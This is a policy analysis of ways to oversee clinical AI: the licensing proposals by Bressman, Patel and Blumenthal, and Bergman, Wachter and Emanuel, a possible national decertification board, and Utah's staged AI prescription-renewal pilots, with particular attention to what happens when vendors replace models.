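Most hospitals cannot retest every new model. They also don't check everything a new doctor does, relying instead on exams, supervised training, a licence, and a board that can revoke it. Several groups of health policy researchers have proposed overseeing clinical AI in the same way. None of their proposals has become law, but Utah already allows AI systems to renew or issue some prescriptions in staged pilots, with less supervision at each stage.

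### Proposals to license AI like a clinician

Eric Bressman and three colleagues argued for licensing clinical AI in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, published in November 2025 and summarised by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, describes another version of the proposal by Bakul Patel, who works on digital health strategy at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, followed in April 2026 and covers systems that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each one.

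| | Bressman and colleagues | Patel and Blumenthal | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance exam | New national board exams for AI, one for each defined skill | The certification exams that clinicians take | At least the median human score on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty exam |
| Supervised practice | A pilot in an accredited health system | Supervision by expert clinicians, as in a residency | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing the cases |
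| Renewal | Updated benchmarks every year, plus clinical results | Retraining and recertification over time | Every one or two years, with monitoring in between |
| Who certifies | A federal digital licensing board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards | The FDA or a new national review board | A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the US health department |

Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. An AI system that had passed its exams would see patients there under supervision, then receive a licence for a defined set of tasks. The licence might allow it to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

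Patel and Blumenthal would fund certification through public-private partnerships, while Bergman would charge developers fees, as the FDA does. Fees could pay for enough reviewers to keep up with new models, but they would make the certifying office depend on income from the companies it judges. A flat fee for each new version would also burden small companies, though not OpenAI, and might lead them to delay updates that fix known errors.

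The entrance exam would keep out few current models, because the best ones already get nearly full marks on licensing questions. High scores are also a poor guide to how well people do with a model's help, as the Oxford study found. New exams written for AI could be more demanding, if someone revised them as often as living guidelines are supposed to be. Either way, licensing would have to rely mainly on the supervised period.

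In August 2026, Emanuel and three co-authors argued that where AI alone is consistently better than clinicians alone, clinicians who correct it will probably make care worse, according to Medical Economics. One co-author, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies. Their argument is compatible with the case for supervision if clinicians supervise a tool before it gets its licence and step back afterwards. But if doctors overrule the tool during the trial period, the patients' results will partly reflect the doctors' decisions. To assess the tool separately, the clinic could record its decision before anyone changes it, then have another clinician judge both decisions without knowing which was which.

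### A national board with the power to decertify

Patel and Blumenthal call their proposal "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism" and leave open who would run it. One option is a public-private national review board that could certify generative AI for clinical use and later withdraw the certification.

Decertification works only if someone has to act on it. A US doctor who loses a state licence must stop practising. A doctor who loses certification from a private specialty board may continue, although many hospitals and insurers will object. Similarly, a national review board for AI could not force anyone to stop using a decertified tool without a law behind it. Its certificates could still matter if large insurers refused to pay for care that used uncertified tools.

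Suppose the board learns that a new version of a triage chatbot misses signs of sepsis in older patients. It could decertify that version and vendors could restore the previous one the same day, whereas correcting the same error among thousands of doctors would take years. However, the board would need to know which products use the faulty version. Developers could disclose this in something like the FDA's proposed master files. The board might also hesitate to act if thousands of clinics depended on the tool and had no fallback.

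Bressman and colleagues suggest a wider range of penalties. Their digital licensing board could put a system on probation, require extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke its licence. It would also keep a public database of the models it had disciplined. Milder penalties would make the board more willing to act, and the database would let outsiders see how often it acted.

Industry influence is a serious risk for a public-private board, because the board would need members who understand the models, and many of those people work for developers or used to. Patel's employer makes models that such a board might certify. The proposal could still be good, but most of the board's members would need to have no financial ties to developers.

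### Where a model differs from a doctor

Renewing a doctor's licence every year or two is reasonable because a doctor's competence usually changes slowly, but a vendor can replace a model overnight. If a new generation arrives every six to nine months, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate, a product that adopts each one will change once or twice during a one-year licence and up to four times during a two-year one. A vendor could release and replace some versions between renewals without anyone examining them.

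A licence also covers one doctor, whose mistakes affect only that doctor's patients. Suppose a dangerous drug interaction comes up in one consultation in 500. A doctor who doesn't know about it will miss it eight times in a year of 4,000 consultations. A model with the same gap that handles 100,000 consultations a day will miss it 200 times a day. Doctors also have different gaps, so a colleague or pharmacist may notice the error. If the pharmacy's software runs on the same model, it could easily miss the interaction too.

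Medical exams test a sample of what doctors need to know and rely on assumptions about the rest. Examiners can assume that someone who answers a question about asthma correctly will also notice when a patient is struggling to breathe, but GPT-4o's contradictory advice in the Oxford study showed that they cannot assume this of a model.

Proponents have answers to some of these objections. Patel and Blumenthal say that physician certification is not a "literal blueprint" for their system, and that device review is a worse fit because nobody can test every interaction before a product goes on sale. Bressman and colleagues would let each hospital decide which of a tool's licensed tasks to allow, and withdraw permission if results fell below a threshold. Hospitals already do this with surgeons. Local control would help catch local problems, but small hospitals would again lack the staff to do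 it well.

These measures do not fully deal with model replacement. Most commercial generative tools do not learn from the patients they see. They stay much the same until a company changes them, and then they can change a great deal at once. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven that generative tools "behave more like learning systems rather than static devices", but this is misleading for most commercial products. An update is more like a new doctor taking over the old one's licence than a doctor taking a refresher course. A licensing law could tie each licence to one version and require a new test for its replacement.

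Lawmakers would also have to decide what to license. According to CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, Bressman and colleagues propose giving the developer a licence for the base model. Bergman prefers to license a model for a defined role in a particular setting. In the interview, Bergman criticised a White House plan to review powerful models before release, arguing that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". Licensing by setting would catch more errors, since a vendor's instructions and documents can also cause them, but one new model could force hundreds of products to requalify at once.

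Bergman wants Congress to create the new office by statute and make its certificates binding on the states. States were already considering more than 250 bills on AI in mid-2026, according to Penn LDI. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model laws for state legislators, has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* that would make AI a recognised type of healthcare provider. Bressman understands why states want to move faster than Congress, but warns them to set clear standards instead of "letting model developers set the terms".

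### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, like the UK's AI Airlock. The office can suspend state rules for one company for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions, to gather evidence on whether the rules should change. Its *Regulatory Relief Process* has eight steps, including a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, which outside experts review, and a demonstration in which the office tries to make the product fail.

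The first clinical pilot, with the company Doctronic, went live in January 2026. Its AI system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Each renewal costs $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks pharmacy records, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses, and then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract (Mello, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026).

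A second company, Legion Health, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The third, Nolla Health, goes further and starts new treatment. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that adults can get topical acne medicines without an office visit, starting at $4.99 a month. The system assesses facial images and structured clinical data, and can choose only treatments that clinicians have approved in advance. It turns away patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

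The table draws on Utah's contract with Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's account of the Legion pilot, its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
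| Physician reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Physician checks a sample | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly | Weekly |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure in the original contract | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |

Accounts of the Nolla stages differ, but according to the state's own page, two physicians approve each early prescription, and monthly audits cover at least 10% in the last stage. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier real cases. The pilot runs until October 2027 and is too new to have results.

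### Early results and objections

Doctronic's results for the first five months appeared in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

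The 97% figure is less useful because only cases the first physician had doubts about went to a second, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. Neither figure would meet the 98% that Legion needs, but a request for more information is a mild form of disagreement. About three months into the pilot, the state reported no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst.

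Agreement rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians disagree with each other. Utah now expects companies to publish both the agreement rate and the rate of disagreement among physicians, which would show whether 91% agreement is a problem or close to the best anyone could achieve.

Doctors strongly opposed the pilot. On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for its immediate suspension, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust doses and look for side effects, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. This objection is stronger for a language model than the board suggested, because a model that does not reflect a guideline revision could keep renewing the old drug for every patient.

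The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that physicians still approved every renewal, that the system asks whether the drug is working, and that patients must see a clinician at regular intervals. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory. The state and the board have since set up a working group that comments on new proposals. The state also made Doctronic qualify separately for each group of drugs and removed two drugs from the list, butalbital (a barbiturate in some headache pills) and flecainide (a heart rhythm drug).

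The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to the design itself, warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" as the stages progress. That is true, but doctors who review continuously tend to check less carefully when they seldom find an error. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. If Nolla's system is a medical device, it may need the FDA's permission, whatever Utah has agreed to. Utah says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority, which leaves open whether the system needs that permission.

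### Whether a new model restarts the stages

Doctronic's contract bases the stages on how many patients the system has handled, and the attached proposal describes the system without naming a model or version. The proposal also provides for regular updates to the system's clinical guidelines and safety settings. Under the original terms, the company could probably have replaced the model after the 1,250th patient, when physicians would be checking as few as one renewal in 20.

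Smaller changes raise the same issue. Physicians thought Doctronic's system had been overly cautious in 31% of the clinical cases it passed to them, and the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more. The additional approvals would come from cases that the earlier version would have passed to physicians, so the 91% agreement rate is weak evidence that they would be safe.

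Utah can respond once something has gone wrong. Companies must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The state also asks applicants how they would return to an earlier stage if performance fell. Neither measure lists a new model as a trigger. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla (2026), all parties must sign any change to the company's protocol, but this would apply to a change of model only if the protocol specifies which model is used. Nolla's short list of creams and gels limits the harm any model could do, though a new one could still misjudge how severe a patient's acne is.

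Restarting the stages need not be expensive. Doctronic has to log its system's decisions, so it could run a new model on 250 recorded cases before switching. A physician spending five minutes on each case could review them all in about 21 hours. Legion's threshold of over 98% would allow at most four disagreements. A model with a true agreement rate of 99% would pass about 89% of the time, while one at 96% would pass only about 3% of the time. The test is therefore good at detecting a general decline but poor at detecting rare, dangerous errors, because a model that made none in 250 cases could still have a true rate of about 1.2%. For this reason, physicians should also approve the new model's first 100 or so live prescriptions.

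Recent Claude models have lasted 12 to 15 months, about as long as a single pilot. The model tested in a pilot may therefore be close to retirement by the time legislators read the final report. Legislators could use the results more safely to decide how a permanent law should supervise each new version than to approve AI prescribing in general.

### How the three approaches compare

The entries for licensing and the review board are partly predictions, because neither exists yet.

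| | Licensing | National review board | Staged pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a fresh check | A renewal date, or a new version if the law requires it | Complaints, monitoring results or a renewal date | Poor results or a serious incident |
| How fast it can act | Months, if the company can contest the decision; faster in an emergency | Days, if it has good data and the will to act | At once, because the state can end a pilot at any time |
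| Legal power | Strong, but Congress has to create it | Weak, unless a law or insurers require its certificate | Strong over one company, but only under state law |
| Cost | High: exams, supervised sites and permanent staff | Moderate, shared by government and industry | Physicians' time for the company, audits for the state |
| How it could fail | Models pass outdated exams; too many updates for reviewers to handle | The board avoids decertifying a popular tool | A new model arrives after close supervision has ended |
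| How industry could capture it | Large developers fund the office and shape exams that smaller rivals cannot afford | Developers supply most of the experts | The company negotiates its own terms and employs the reviewing doctors |

Utah's office faces a conflict because it must both protect the public and foster innovation. Companies can also use their annual reports to ask for a permanent change in the law, which gives them a reason to present the results favourably. Published contracts, independent audits and the office's power to end a pilot without giving a reason reduce these risks. Companies have no right to a hearing before a pilot is ended. A licence would probably be harder to take away, because US courts generally treat professional licences as property and expect a hearing before a state revokes one.

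Staged pilots are the only one of the three approaches tried with patients, and Utah tightened the terms of its first pilot within about a year. But each pilot contract covers one company in one state, so pilots would be a slow way to supervise hundreds of products across the country. Licensing could cover them all, but Congress would have to act first, and the FDA took more than five years to go from its first discussion paper on AI devices that change over time to final guidance.

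A review board could start sooner as a private body with little initial power. Its most useful early task would be to write a standard clause specifying which tests a company must repeat when it changes its model, and how many patient cases physicians must then review. Without waiting for Congress, states could add the clause to their pilot agreements, and hospitals could add it to their vendor contracts.
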